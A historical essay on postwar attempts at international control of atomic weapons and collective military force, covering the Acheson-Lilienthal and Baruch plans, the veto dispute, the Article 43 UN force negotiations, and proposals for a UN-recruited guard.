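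The scientists explained that the added isotope has the same chemical properties as the explosive one, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. To separate them, a government would need a smaller plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge. Building it and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or some months if the plant already existed. In some cases, denatured material could still make a bomb, though a much weaker one.

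The statement did not contradict the consultants, who had never claimed that denaturing was enough by itself, but it showed how much the "safe" category depended on the rest of the plan. The consultants had estimated that a government diverting the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. That estimate holds only if there is no hidden separation plant, and the scientists warned against counting on even a year without reasonable assurance that none existed. So denatured fuel was a useful precaution only where the Authority's other means of detection were already working. Wu adds that 25 years later nobody had demonstrated the principle in practice. Without denaturing, large power reactors would have moved to the dangerous list, and the Authority would have come close to the total monopoly that the consultants wanted to avoid.

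The plan also assumed that rich uranium ore was rare. The consultants knew that traces of uranium were widespread, but geologists had told them that high concentrations occurred only under special conditions, which would limit the areas to search and control. Baruch's mining adviser, Fred Searls, already doubted in 1946 that an agency could manage all the sources. By the 1950s prospectors had found much more ore than expected, and Summerscales thinks this made control of the mines unworkable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, concentrates on regulation and oversight and does not own the world's uranium, which makes it much closer to the inspectorate the consultants had rejected.

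### Who would work for the Authority

The consultants expected research to solve the Authority's recruitment problem. Designing reactors and exploring for ore would offer scientists a career, much as the young airlines had attracted able people, and would teach staff enough to recognise a suspicious development elsewhere. The consultants also wanted the Authority to study atomic explosives, so that nobody could discover an easier route to the bomb before it did.

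Giving the Authority the world's only lawful weapons laboratory was the most original part of the design and a plausible way to keep inspectors from falling behind, but it created other problems. The consultants wanted staff from many countries, but in 1946 most people with practical experience of making atomic weapons had acquired it in the American project. The Authority would have to begin either with a largely American technical staff, which Moscow could hardly have regarded as neutral, or with people who were still learning. It would also be training specialists who could later go home. The consultants accepted that knowledge would spread, and looked for security in control of materials instead. The Soviet government was less comfortable with the Authority doing weapons research, and in its proposed amendments to the UN commission's findings in 1947, it raised the question of whether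 the Authority should have the right to do such research at all.

### Foreign ownership in a planned economy

In the Soviet Union the state decided what the economy would produce and where, but the Authority would have placed the dangerous plants according to the strategic balance between countries, regardless of local need for power. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* tried to soften this by letting each government choose the site within its borders, take over the electricity as it left the plant, and distribute it as it liked. It also suggested allocating the safe power plants by competitive bids among nations, expecting countries short of coal and water power to offer the most.

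The Authority would still have decided how much the plants produced and when they shut down, and the charter would have set only basic principles for the price. Soviet planners would have had to build factories around a power supply they did not control. Soviet officials also knew that they had few reliable votes in the UN. Gromyko, by now the Soviet delegate to the Atomic Energy Commission, called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and predicted that it would lead to interference in the internal life of states. The Authority's geologists would have needed a standing right to resurvey any region. Wu cites the historian Adam Ulam's view that the regime feared foreigners would discover how weak the war had left the country.

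Capitalists disliked the idea too. One mining executive told Baruch that an international administration would upset wages and be very difficult to manage. Another objection was that international ownership violated the rights of private enterprise. Baruch's colleague John Hancock argued that a country would not accept international ownership if its uranium was a by-product of mining that mattered to its economy. The American proposal therefore backed away from outright ownership of the mines.

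In its second report, in September 1947, the majority on the UN commission tried to address the fear of arbitrary power. The agency would own materials and plants only as a trustee for the member states, and the treaty itself would set the principles for distributing them among countries. The Soviet Union voted against the report. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarises a draft directive that the Soviet delegation had in November 1948, according to which national production quotas were of no use unless states first prohibited atomic weapons.

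Better terms on electricity would probably not have changed the outcome. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, seven months before the consultants finished their work, and Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

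## Punishment without a veto: the Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, added the penalties that the consultants had left out. On 17 March 1946, the day Acheson's committee sent in its report, Truman had asked him to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

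The Senate would have to ratify any treaty, so Truman needed a negotiator it trusted. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, attribute the choice of Baruch largely to his standing with Congress and conservatives. In the spring of 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring had just broken, and Congress was arguing over how much say the military should have in the American atomic programme. The two issues became entangled, and scientists who favoured international control spent much of the year lobbying over the domestic atomic energy bill instead. Wu notes that the resulting law prohibited sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable" international safeguards existed.

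Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and he feared that its publication had limited his options. He chose his own advisers, mostly friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy. Truman soon regretted appointing him and later attributed Baruch's conduct to a need for "public recognition". Yet after several months of argument, Baruch kept most of the report's plan.

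### What Baruch added

Baruch presented the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech he asked that the treaty fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
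- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one.

Most of these are things a government would do before it had a bomb, and Baruch wanted other governments to act at that point. The consultants expected a year's notice after a seizure, but he warned that it might be shorter if the state had prepared in secret. He said punishment had to be "immediate, swift, and sure". He suggested that the UN could also hold individuals responsible, on the principles the Allies were then applying at Nuremberg.

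Baruch also objected to the Security Council veto. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. He asked for an exception to the veto only in atomic matters.

Baruch said penalties could be as serious "as the nations may wish" and did not specify who would carry them out. *The Manhattan Project* describes him as wanting simple majority rule, but his speech contained no voting rule.

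Truman agreed with Baruch about the veto. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, the president believed that the Second World War could have been avoided if Henry Stimson, secretary of state when Japan invaded Manchuria, had been able to threaten force. Some of Truman's diplomats were less enthusiastic. Two weeks after the speech, Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, advised Acheson that it was unwise to discuss enforcement while the commission should still be exploring what an international authority would do.

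### The argument over the veto

Baruch argued that states had already tried renouncing weapons without guarantees, and it had failed. He thought no country would give up a winning weapon in exchange for promises. If the veto remained, a permanent member could use it to escape punishment. He also warned that "the bomb does not wait upon debate", so there would be little time to argue.

The columnist Walter Lippmann attacked the idea in print within a week. Acheson and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, held much the same view. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Wallace argued that once a treaty was in force, the other signatories could respond to a violation however they thought necessary, including by going to war. No vote in the Security Council could stop them, so the veto question was "meaningless".

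Acheson went further in private. Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation* records three hours of Acheson's views on 2 November 1946. Acheson said that no marshal or sheriff existed who could enforce the law automatically, and that no sanction was automatic either. He predicted that if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the world would divide almost immediately into two blocs of roughly equal power, and there would be war. He called talk of enforcement "paper talk" and said the forces foreseen in the Charter would be no good against a major power. He still thought an enforcement system was necessary, but warned against relying on it too heavily.

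This objection changes the earlier condition for deterring a cheat, *q* × *F* > 1, which assumed that punishment always follows detection. If it follows only with probability *r*, the condition becomes *q* × *r* × *F* > 1. With a penalty of 2 and a 90 per cent chance of detection, the other states must punish detected cheating more than about 56 per cent of the time. Abolishing the veto raises *r* only if a veto would otherwise have stopped them. Against the United States or the Soviet Union, the main obstacle was the harm they would suffer in fighting a great power, which is the same under any voting rule.

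Baruch's colleague John Hancock had doubts about *r*. In April, Oppenheimer had told Baruch's team that the American people would act quickly against a violator. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Hancock (1946) recalled German and Japanese rearmament, which nobody had gone to war over even though everyone knew about it. He thought that attacking with atomic bombs because another country had broken the rules would severely strain Americans' moral fibre, and he called this the crux of the issue.

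I think Acheson, Lippmann and Wallace were right about the case that worried everyone, but "meaningless" is too strong.

A permanent member could also use its veto to shield a smaller ally, and in that case the vote might well decide whether anyone acted. A lawful verdict could bring hesitant governments into a coalition. A veto could also obstruct routine inspections long before any violation. The commission's majority addressed that danger separately, stating in a text preserved by the National Library of New Zealand that no government could use a veto to obstruct "the course of control or inspection".

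The majority also adopted a clause that offered a way around the Council. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reports that, under this clause, a grave violation might give rise to the Charter's right of self-defence. Baruch's staff had been working on this reading of Article 51 in the autumn, partly to escape the veto dispute. The article refers to an armed attack, and seizing a uranium plant is not obviously one, so the clause would have had some legal value. But it also made the ban on vetoes less necessary, since governments willing to fight would no longer need the Council's permission.

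The Soviet government's main fear was of being outvoted. In December 1945 it had agreed to the commission only on condition that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters, because most members of the General Assembly were closer to the United States. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international control body to be American in reality. A recent Russian account, Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), repeats the complaint that the majority "clearly belonged to the United States". The commission's vote supports this complaint, since only Poland among the other eleven members sided with the Soviet Union. An offence such as "wilful interference" leaves much room for judgement, and the Soviet Union could expect the judges to be mostly American allies.

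### What to punish a violator with

Baruch had promised sure punishment without deciding whether any atomic bombs should remain to carry it out. His team asked American military representatives for help on 22 August, and the US State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) record several options.

| Arrangement | Argument for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The United States keeps a stock in trust, for use when the Security Council calls | Reprisal would be quick | Other countries would not accept it |
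| The UN force holds the bombs itself | No single country would hold them | With bombs in existence, there would be very little warning of an attack |
| Several powers each hold some of the components | No country could use them alone | A veto could block their use, and assembly would take time |
| Nobody has any bombs | A cheat would need longer to prepare, giving more warning | The first country to build one would gain an enormous advantage |

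The meeting did not choose among the options. Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's advisers, suggested starting with American trusteeship, then moving to a UN stock, and finally to destruction.

Some of Baruch's team wanted to keep the veto over American disarmament, even though they wanted to stop violators from using it to escape punishment. General George Kenney suggested that the Military Staff Committee should check whether other countries had met the conditions for the United States to dispose of its bombs. Because the committee reported to the Security Council, this would have "the merit of retaining the veto". Eberstadt thought it a very good idea.

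### From the speech to the vote

Gromyko answered Baruch on 19 June with a proposal to ban atomic weapons first and keep the veto. In July he rejected the American plan both as a whole and in its parts. Neither government moved much after that. Hancock told the August meeting that the delegation had "no intention whatever" of compromising on basic principles, although he had avoided saying so to Gromyko. Whether or not Russia accepted, Groves wanted the talks to show the world that it had been given every chance, so that the United States could count on support for whatever it did next.

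The Americans' disagreement became public in September, when newspapers printed a letter Wallace had written criticising the plan. Truman demanded his resignation on 20 September, mainly because Wallace had attacked the administration's whole policy towards Russia. The notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* describe a last meeting at which Baruch and Wallace failed to agree on the facts, followed by a public row in October.

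By November Baruch wanted a vote. Acheson doubted that Baruch had the ten supporters he was counting on, and had definite information that the British disagreed with Baruch's position. Another official, Benjamin Cohen, thought that even countries that agreed with Baruch might not want to vote against the Russians. Acheson and his colleagues decided that Baruch should have his vote anyway, but to take stock rather than to make a final break.

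Baruch put his proposals to the commission on 5 December. At the end of the month it approved a report containing them by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman called the vote a tribute to the fairness of the proposal. Acheson's doubts suggest that the vote also reflected a reluctance to oppose the United States in public. The commission could only make recommendations, and its report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch resigned a few days later.

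### What Stalin and Molotov wanted

In 2020, the Wilson Center published cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, with a commentary by the historian David Holloway. Most of the cables date from the last three months of 1946, when Molotov was at the UN in New York.

Skobeltsyn had warned Molotov on 12 October that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan the next day in a speech to the General Assembly, calling it a device to preserve the American monopoly. When the Americans pointed out that his proposals left out international control, he suggested adding permanent inspection bodies "in the Security Council system". Stalin approved within two days, commenting only that inspection of atomic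 energy should be separate from inspection of other arms cuts, because the latter inspection would be temporary.

This apparent concession did not resolve the veto dispute, because the inspectors would have belonged to a system in which the Soviet Union had a veto. Molotov proposed it in response to criticism of how the Soviet position looked. Holloway concludes that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and that this required a reasonable-sounding alternative. He also finds no evidence in the cables that either man thought agreement possible or even desirable. His reading seems the better one, although cables from late 1946 cannot show what Stalin might have accepted a year earlier.

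In a private conversation that same autumn, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Lindsay concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection.

### Deadlock, and a weaker agency

In March 1947 the Security Council sent the problem back to the commission, which produced a second report that September and admitted stalemate in its third, in May 1948. The General Assembly pressed for more talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected, and the talks stopped that November. The General Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952 and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission.

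The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, grew out of President Eisenhower's December 1953 proposal to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Soviet government was sceptical at first but joined the negotiations, where it supported India and other developing countries in resisting safeguards. The agency can withdraw its own assistance from a country that breaks the rules and report it to the Security Council. Any further penalty is up to the Council, where any permanent member can veto it.

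### Whether a better offer could have worked

Stalin's bomb programme is the strongest reason to think no offer would have succeeded. Hopes were also low in Moscow before Baruch spoke. In May 1946 Maxim Litvinov, a former foreign minister, told the American ambassador that the best he could hope for was "a prolonged armed truce", according to a telegram in the US State Department's files. Near the end of the war Litvinov had hoped for real cooperation, but he thought the wrong path had since been chosen.

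American attachment to the bomb was nearly as great an obstacle. Wu records that the US Army had discharged almost seven million people by April 1946, which left the bomb as the main counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure about other countries' weapons. Many officials also expected the American monopoly to last for years, so they saw little urgency in giving it up. Gromyko later recalled that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons. If so, each government was building bombs partly because it expected the other to keep them.

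Chace (1996) was more hopeful, suggesting in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson had succeeded. Acheson's version would at least have avoided six months of argument over the veto, an issue Baruch had stressed so much in public that he could hardly retreat. But the Soviet government also objected to foreign ownership and to the order in which the two sides would make concessions, and Sobolev's remark suggests that it objected to any outside control. It is harder to rule out that approaching the Soviets during the war would have worked. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to do this in 1944, but neither did.

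Zaidi and Dafoe judge that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. One was the transparency-security trade-off: inspection thorough enough to reveal Soviet cheating would also have revealed targets for an American attack. Support for control was weak in both governments, their quarrels over Europe and Iran were getting worse, and any transition would have left one side exposed. Clearer policymaking in Washington would probably not have been enough. They suggest that it would have taken something much larger, such as:

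- a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1945;
- far less conflict between the two countries in Europe and Asia;
- equal strength in both atomic and conventional weapons;
- leaders who were much more worried about an arms race;
- an American attack or threat that stopped the Soviet programme.

They caution that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. They therefore recommend studying how people made decisions along the way rather than treating the failure itself as the main evidence.

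Their verdict convincingly answers the idea that better drafting would have saved the plan. It is less convincing as a claim that the outcome had many independent causes, because Soviet secrecy, the refusal to admit inspectors and the crash programme all depended heavily on Stalin. His death could have removed or weakened several of these causes at once.

### Control by ultimatum

Some people wanted to impose control by threatening war while the United States still had a monopoly on the atomic bomb. In his 1949 book *If Russia Strikes*, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that Washington threaten to destroy the Soviet atomic plants with atomic bombs unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, known as a pacifist, also called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. One listener remembered him arguing that America should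 attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb, because a later war would be far worse. Several American generals favoured preventive war, as did the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop.

Eliot's ultimatum would have addressed Acheson's objection, that punishing a great power means war, by threatening war before the Soviet Union had atomic weapons. But the threat would have had to continue for as long as the Soviet government wanted to escape the treaty, and that government would have seen the inspectors as an occupying power. Wallace had rejected preventive war in his letter to Truman of 23 July 1946 (reproduced by UC San Diego), because he thought it so contrary to American principles that it would be possible only under a dictatorship at home.

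The United States was also much weaker than the idea required. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed that 196 atomic bombs were available, when there were about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe give totals of 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. The planners did not know where many of the Soviet atomic plants were, and they expected that a general war would let the Soviet army occupy Europe for at least a year. American public support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

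## National contingents on call: the Article 43 negotiations, 1946 to 1948

In November 1946, Acheson said that the forces foreseen in the Charter would be no good against a major power. Those forces did not yet exist, and officers from the five permanent members were meeting in New York to work out what they should look like.

The Military Staff Committee, the Charter's body for advising the Security Council on military questions, first met in London on 3 February 1946, according to the United Nations' *The Security Council*. Later that month, the Council gave the Committee its first task, which was to study Article 43 from the military point of view. The Council could not sensibly negotiate agreements with individual states until it knew how large the force should be, who would supply which parts, and where the units would be stationed. Progress was slow, and in December the General Assembly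 asked the Council to hurry. The Council then gave the Committee until 30 April 1947.

The Committee met the deadline with 41 draft articles, which the United Nations record of Charter practice prints in full. All five delegations accepted 25 of them. The Soviet Union accepted two more, on setting the force's total strength, on condition that the others adopted its rule for dividing the contributions. That left 14 in dispute. The Soviet delegation disagreed with the other four on nine of these. It also dissented on two more, for which France had its own text as well. The Western powers disagreed among themselves on the last three.

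### Equal or comparable contributions

Everyone agreed that the permanent members should supply most of the force at first. China, France, Britain and the United States accepted a text for draft article 11 under which each permanent member would make a "comparable initial over-all contribution", but the land, sea and air components could "differ widely". The Soviet text required each of the five to send the same number of troops, ships and aircraft, unless the Council allowed an exception at a permanent member's request.

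The Soviet Union appeared to have larger forces, but American forces could strike farther away. Time's *Background for War*, an early Cold War survey, counted 175 Soviet divisions against 15 American ones, although the Soviet divisions were small. In March 1948 the American air force chief, General Carl Spaatz, credited the Soviet Union with 14,000 first-line combat aircraft, about three times the American number, according to Papers Past's *Russian Army's Strength* (1948). Herschel Johnson, the deputy American representative, argued at the UN Security Council's *138th meeting* (1947) on 4 June that long-range aircraft, carriers and amphibious landings had defeated Japan, and that the UN needed the same kind of force. He said members that already had such forces should supply most of them, and the others could contribute other units or facilities. In practice, the United States would have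 provided much of the long-range force.

Gromyko replied two days later, at the UN Security Council's *139th meeting* (1947). He argued that the five powers should contribute equally because they had equal responsibility for peace, and that otherwise a few states would dominate the force and might use it for their own ends. He also thought that a small force would be enough now that Germany and Japan were beaten, and that weaker powers could match the stronger ones' contributions to a force that size.

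Under the Soviet rule, the weakest contributor in each branch would have set the limit for everyone. If one of the five could spare only 50 bombers, the five together could supply only 250, however many the Americans had. Gromyko answered that the Council could make exceptions, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any exception it disliked. The French delegation thought it utopian to expect equal contributions from such different armed forces, and the Belgian representative, Fernand van Langenhove, was inclined to agree.

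This dispute led to another about air power. The four powers wanted to base the strength and readiness of the air contingents on the urgent-action duty in Article 45, whereas the Soviet Union wanted the Council to decide both within limits set by the special agreements. Geib (1974), in *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping*, notes that the four powers' approach would have justified a more powerful air force than the Soviet Union thought necessary.

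### Bases, passage and withdrawal

The next group of disputes concerned troops outside their own countries.

| Question | United States, Britain and China | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Where units wait when not in use | Any territory or waters they have a legal right to enter | Their own country, or defeated enemy states under Allied control |
| When they leave after an operation | "As soon as possible", on dates the Council sets, for the locations in their agreements | Within 30 to 90 days, for home, unless the Council decides otherwise |
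| Bases | Every member guarantees the use of its available bases as the force requires | No provision |
| Rights of passage | A general guarantee, with details to follow | Only what a state grants in a specific agreement |

France accepted the Western text on withdrawal and offered its own wording on the other points. Gromyko considered the French wording much the same as the Western text.

American strategy depended on bases. Johnson told the Council that the huge forces his country had raised during the war could not have struck the enemy without bases nearby. American units were already stationed around the world, and he wanted the UN to use this "natural advantage". The Soviet army could march into much of Europe and Asia from its own territory, so the Soviet Union needed bases less and had more reason to worry about American ones.

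Gromyko objected that Article 43 mentions armed forces, assistance, facilities and rights of passage, but not bases. He said that a foreign garrison would put political pressure on its host, and that an agreement with the Council would make the garrison practically permanent. Molotov (1946), in *Armed Forces of the United Nations on Foreign Territory*, had already raised the issue of troops in non-enemy states at the General Assembly. The Charter's wording did not settle the question, since "facilities" could easily include an airfield. But the Soviet Union also rejected a draft article that left each host in control and command of its own bases, probably because accepting it would have conceded that bases belonged in the agreements at all.

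The withdrawal texts were similar, but the veto would have had opposite effects under them. Under the Western text, the Council had to set the withdrawal dates, so a permanent member with troops abroad could block the decision and leave them there. Under the Soviet text, the troops had to go home unless the Council voted to keep them, and any permanent member could block that vote. Gromyko said the phrase "as soon as possible" would become a pretext for staying. The Soviet Union was in a weak position to object, because Iran had complained to the Council in January 1946 about Soviet troops who remained there after the war.

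### Emergencies, supplies and a supreme commander

China and France wanted members to be able to take back their contingents in self-defence or in a "national emergency", if they promised to return them as soon as possible. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all rejected this exception, which would have let a government declare an emergency on the day the Council called for its troops. The French had written a similar exception for self-defence into both of their 1932 plans.

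The delegations also disagreed about states that could not keep their own units supplied. The Americans, British and Chinese wanted the Council to negotiate help from other members, with their consent. France and the Soviet Union wanted the Council to be able to grant exceptions by special decision. The richest members would probably have had to fill the gaps, which may explain why the Americans and British insisted on consent.

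Britain and France wanted the Council to be able to appoint a "supreme commander" and separate commanders-in-chief for land, sea and air, while China, the Soviet Union and the United States wanted only an "over-all commander". The additional posts would have given the middling powers a chance at senior commands under an American or Soviet general. Neither proposal required the Council to appoint anyone, and a veto could have blocked any candidate.

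### The estimates of June 1947

On 25 June the Council asked the Committee for a provisional estimate of the whole force, and received an answer on 30 June. The Soviet officers gave no figures. Chronicle (Levin)'s *Estimates of Police Force for U.N.O* (1947) quotes their explanation that even a preliminary estimate was "impossible" until the Council had decided on general principles, though they submitted one by the end of July. The Western figures below come from a Harvard Crimson news round-up that included the UN force, *House Passes Legislation Enabling Hawaii To Form Constitution, Become the 49th State*, and the Soviet figures come from Geib.

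| | United States | Britain (China agreeing) | France | Soviet Union (not in the June reply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 20 divisions | 8 to 12 divisions | 16 divisions | 125,000 men |
| Bombers | 1,250 | 600 | 775 | 600 |
| Fighters | 2,250 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Other aircraft | 300 | 200 | 200 | none listed |
| Battleships | 3 | 2 | 3 | none listed |
| Aircraft carriers | 6 | 4 | 6 | none listed |
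| Cruisers | 15 | 6 | 9 | 5 to 6 |
| Destroyers | 84 | 24 | 18 to 24 | 24 |
| Submarines | 90 | 12 | 12 | none listed |

The Soviet estimate was close to the British one, apart from the larger warships and the submarines, but the Americans wanted about three times as many aircraft as anyone else. The Soviet total of 125,000 men would make roughly nine full-strength American divisions of about 14,000 men each. If the five powers had split the Soviet force equally, each would have supplied 25,000 men and 120 bombers, which makes it easier to understand Gromyko's claim that weaker powers could keep up. Size alone should not have made agreement impossible.

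### Deadlock

Between 18 and 30 June, the Council provisionally adopted all 25 articles that the Committee had agreed on, with a few amendments. It then took up draft article 11 but could not agree on it, even after the Committee explained on 7 July what "initial" contributions meant. The debate stopped on 15 July, before the Council had considered any of the other 13 disputed articles. The subject stayed on the Council's list of pending business, but the Council did not return to it.

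The Committee carried on for another year. One of its subcommittees spent the autumn trying to reconcile the force estimates and reported on 23 December, and the full Committee spent much of the first half of 1948 on that report. In *Letter dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman*, the Committee's Soviet chairman, Vasiliev (1948), told the Council that it had to settle the principles before the Committee could make further progress. This returned the problem to the Council, which had referred it to the Committee for military advice. The naval historian Eric Grove, quoted by Global Policy Forum, called the Committee "a sterile monument to the faded hopes" of the UN's founders.

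### What the agreed articles would have created

Even if the five powers had settled every dispute, the result would still have been a loose collection of national armies. Under the 25 agreed articles, the force would consist of units from members' regular forces, and nobody would press a government to enlarge its army to supply them. The units would stay under exclusive national command until the Council called for them, a decision subject to the veto. They would then come under the Council's "control", a term sensitive enough that the Military Staff Committee specified its French and Russian translations. The Committee would direct strategy, but each contingent would keep its own commander and its own country's discipline. The commander could also communicate directly with his government "on all matters", so a government that changed its mind during a campaign could tell him directly.

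The veto also meant that the force could never have fought a permanent member. Van Langenhove told the Council on 4 June that the system would not apply to wars by a great power, which were the only ones likely to break the peace of the world. In the earlier condition for deterring a cheat, *q* × *r* × *F* > 1, the chance of punishment by this force, *r*, would have been zero for the five permanent members, however many bombers the force had.

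This makes the Soviet anxiety puzzling. Geib thinks the Soviets feared that the United States would use a large force against them anyway. The agreed articles made that fear reasonable. An American bomber group assigned to the UN would have remained an ordinary American unit until the Council called for it. Under the Western text, it could have waited with the UN's approval at a base near the Soviet border.

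The Cold War explains the deadlock of 1947 better than the design of the force does. The disputes over bases, location and withdrawal mattered so much because each side was thinking about a war with the other, and the force estimates suggest that governments on better terms could have compromised. Such a force might have been useful against a small aggressor that no permanent member wanted to protect. But the design gave each of the five permanent members a veto over the negotiations as well as over the force, and it asked them to give up some freedom of action in return for a force that could not protect them from one another. No state signed an Article 43 agreement after the Cold War ended either, but this is only moderately strong evidence against the design, because by then the Security Council had found another way to use force.

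### Korea, Uniting for Peace and authorised coalitions

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, during the Soviet boycott of the Council. With no forces of its own, the Council recommended that members help South Korea, and in July it asked those sending troops to put them under an American command, whose commander the United States chose. The Military Staff Committee did not direct the campaign, and each government decided how much to send.

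Once the Soviet delegate returned, he could block further Council action, so the Americans turned to the General Assembly. In November 1950 the Assembly passed the Uniting for Peace resolution, which allowed it to meet at short notice and recommend collective measures, including armed force, if a veto stopped the Council from acting. The Assembly also asked each member to keep units in its own army trained and ready for UN service, and set up a panel of military experts to advise on them. The Assembly could only recommend action, and members could still use the units for their own defence. Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet foreign minister, nonetheless said the arrangement would make the Secretary-General a commander-in-chief "riding on a white horse". The Assembly also urged the Council to revive Article 43, but the Council never did so.

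The Korean arrangement proved more durable, and the Council used a similar one after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It authorised willing states to drive Iraq out, and a coalition under American command did so early in 1991. HistoryNet cites Korea and Kuwait as the examples of the Council reversing aggression by military force. In such a coalition, the Council gives legal permission and a powerful state supplies the commander and most of the troops. This avoids nearly everything the Military Staff Committee argued about, but a victim of aggression can count on help only if a state with a strong enough army wants to lead.

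## Soldiers recruited by the UN itself: from the 1948 Guard to the present

The coalitions that fought in Korea and Kuwait needed a powerful state willing to risk its own soldiers. Since 1948, officials and academics have repeatedly proposed that the UN hire soldiers itself. Recruits would enlist as individuals, as foreigners do in the French Foreign Legion, so no government would have to send its own army into another country's war.

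The American academics Kaysen and Rathjens give the clearest argument for this in *The case for a UN force*. They point out that members of the Security Council in effect vote twice on any intervention, once on the resolution and again when they decide whether to supply troops, equipment and money. So *r*, the chance that anyone acts, is the product of two chances. If the Council authorises force half the time, and governments then send enough troops 40 per cent of the time, *r* is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. With soldiers already on the UN payroll, the second chance could rise to nearly 1 and *r* to nearly 0.5. *r* could go higher only if the Council also became more willing to authorise force, which Kaysen and Rathjens expect because governments fear casualties among their own troops more than among volunteers.

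### Trygve Lie's Guard

Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, raised the idea of a UN guard over lunch with the American secretary of state, George Marshall, on 25 May 1948. The Article 43 talks had stalled, and the first Arab-Israeli war was ten days old. *Creation of a United Nations Security Guard*, a position paper by the United States Mission to the UN that August, reports that Lie had in mind 1,000 to 5,000 men, mostly from smaller countries. They would guard UN missions and polling stations, and perhaps carry out a Council decision to prevent fighting in a small area.

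The Americans preferred 300 to 500 lightly armed men, hired individually as UN staff and kept separate from Article 43. Warren Austin, their ambassador to the UN, did not want the Council to use the guard for enforcement. American officials thought that its symbolic effect would far exceed its strength, and that supporting it would make it harder for Moscow to blame Washington for the UN's weakness. They had already run into the problem the guard was meant to solve when Lie was planning a force of 1,000 to keep Jerusalem demilitarised. The United States told him it could neither send troops nor recruit Americans, so he should do the recruiting himself.

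On 28 September the United Nations (1948) published Lie's formal proposal, which reduced the guard to 800 men. Three hundred would serve permanently, and 500 reservists would wait at home in national groups of five or ten, on a small retainer. Lie thought that even a small guard might have prevented some of the deaths among UN staff in Palestine, where gunmen had killed the UN mediator, Folke Bernadotte, eleven days earlier. The guards would carry nothing heavier than light automatic weapons. They could protect UN people and buildings, patrol places neutralised by a truce, and watch over a vote, but they could not arrest anyone or put down a riot.

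Lie argued that he could hire guards under his ordinary power to appoint staff, as long as the Assembly approved the money. He conceded that this power did not extend to military enforcement under Article 42, so on his own reading of the Charter, the Guard could not have been an enforcement authority. The guards also needed the consent of the country they worked in.

Some governments objected even to this proposal. Herro (2018) records that South Africa doubted the UN could afford it, and that the Soviet Union argued it might cost more than the UN's annual budget. Lie estimated that it would cost no more than $4 million, when the UN was spending roughly $40 million a year. In November 1949 the Assembly settled for a Field Service of drivers, radio operators and security staff, who were normally unarmed.

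Lie tried again in 1951 and 1952, during the Korean War, with a UN Legion and a Volunteer Reserve. *Das Ende der multinationalen UN-Eingreiftruppe (SHIRBRIG)* (Koops, 2011) lists both among the failed attempts to create a UN army.

### Urquhart's volunteers

The UN turned to peacekeeping instead. Governments lent it lightly armed troops, who usually monitored a ceasefire with the consent of both sides. This often worked between states, but much less well in the civil wars of the early 1990s, when militias in Cambodia shot at peacekeepers and rebels in Angola overwhelmed a small group of monitors.

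In June 1993 Brian Urquhart, a former under-secretary-general who had worked on peacekeeping for decades, revived Lie's idea in The New York Review of Books. He admitted that until recently he would have argued against it. He now wanted a force of volunteers who were willing to fight and would arrive early enough to stop a small conflict from growing. He cited an estimate of about $380 million a year for 5,000 light infantry, assuming governments sold the UN surplus equipment below cost. By comparison, all UN peacekeeping cost $1.4 billion in 1992.

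Under Urquhart's proposal, the Security Council would have exclusive authority over the force, and the Secretary-General would direct it from day to day. Member states would support it with aircraft and ships if necessary. Because training such a force would take years, Urquhart suggested starting with volunteers from national armies, who would serve for a limited period. He did not expect the force to fight national armed forces except in unusual cases.

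Urquhart wrote that Lie had received "no governmental support at all". That was a little unfair to the Americans, who had been ready to support a small guard if enough other members did. But their version left out enforcement, the part that interested Urquhart.

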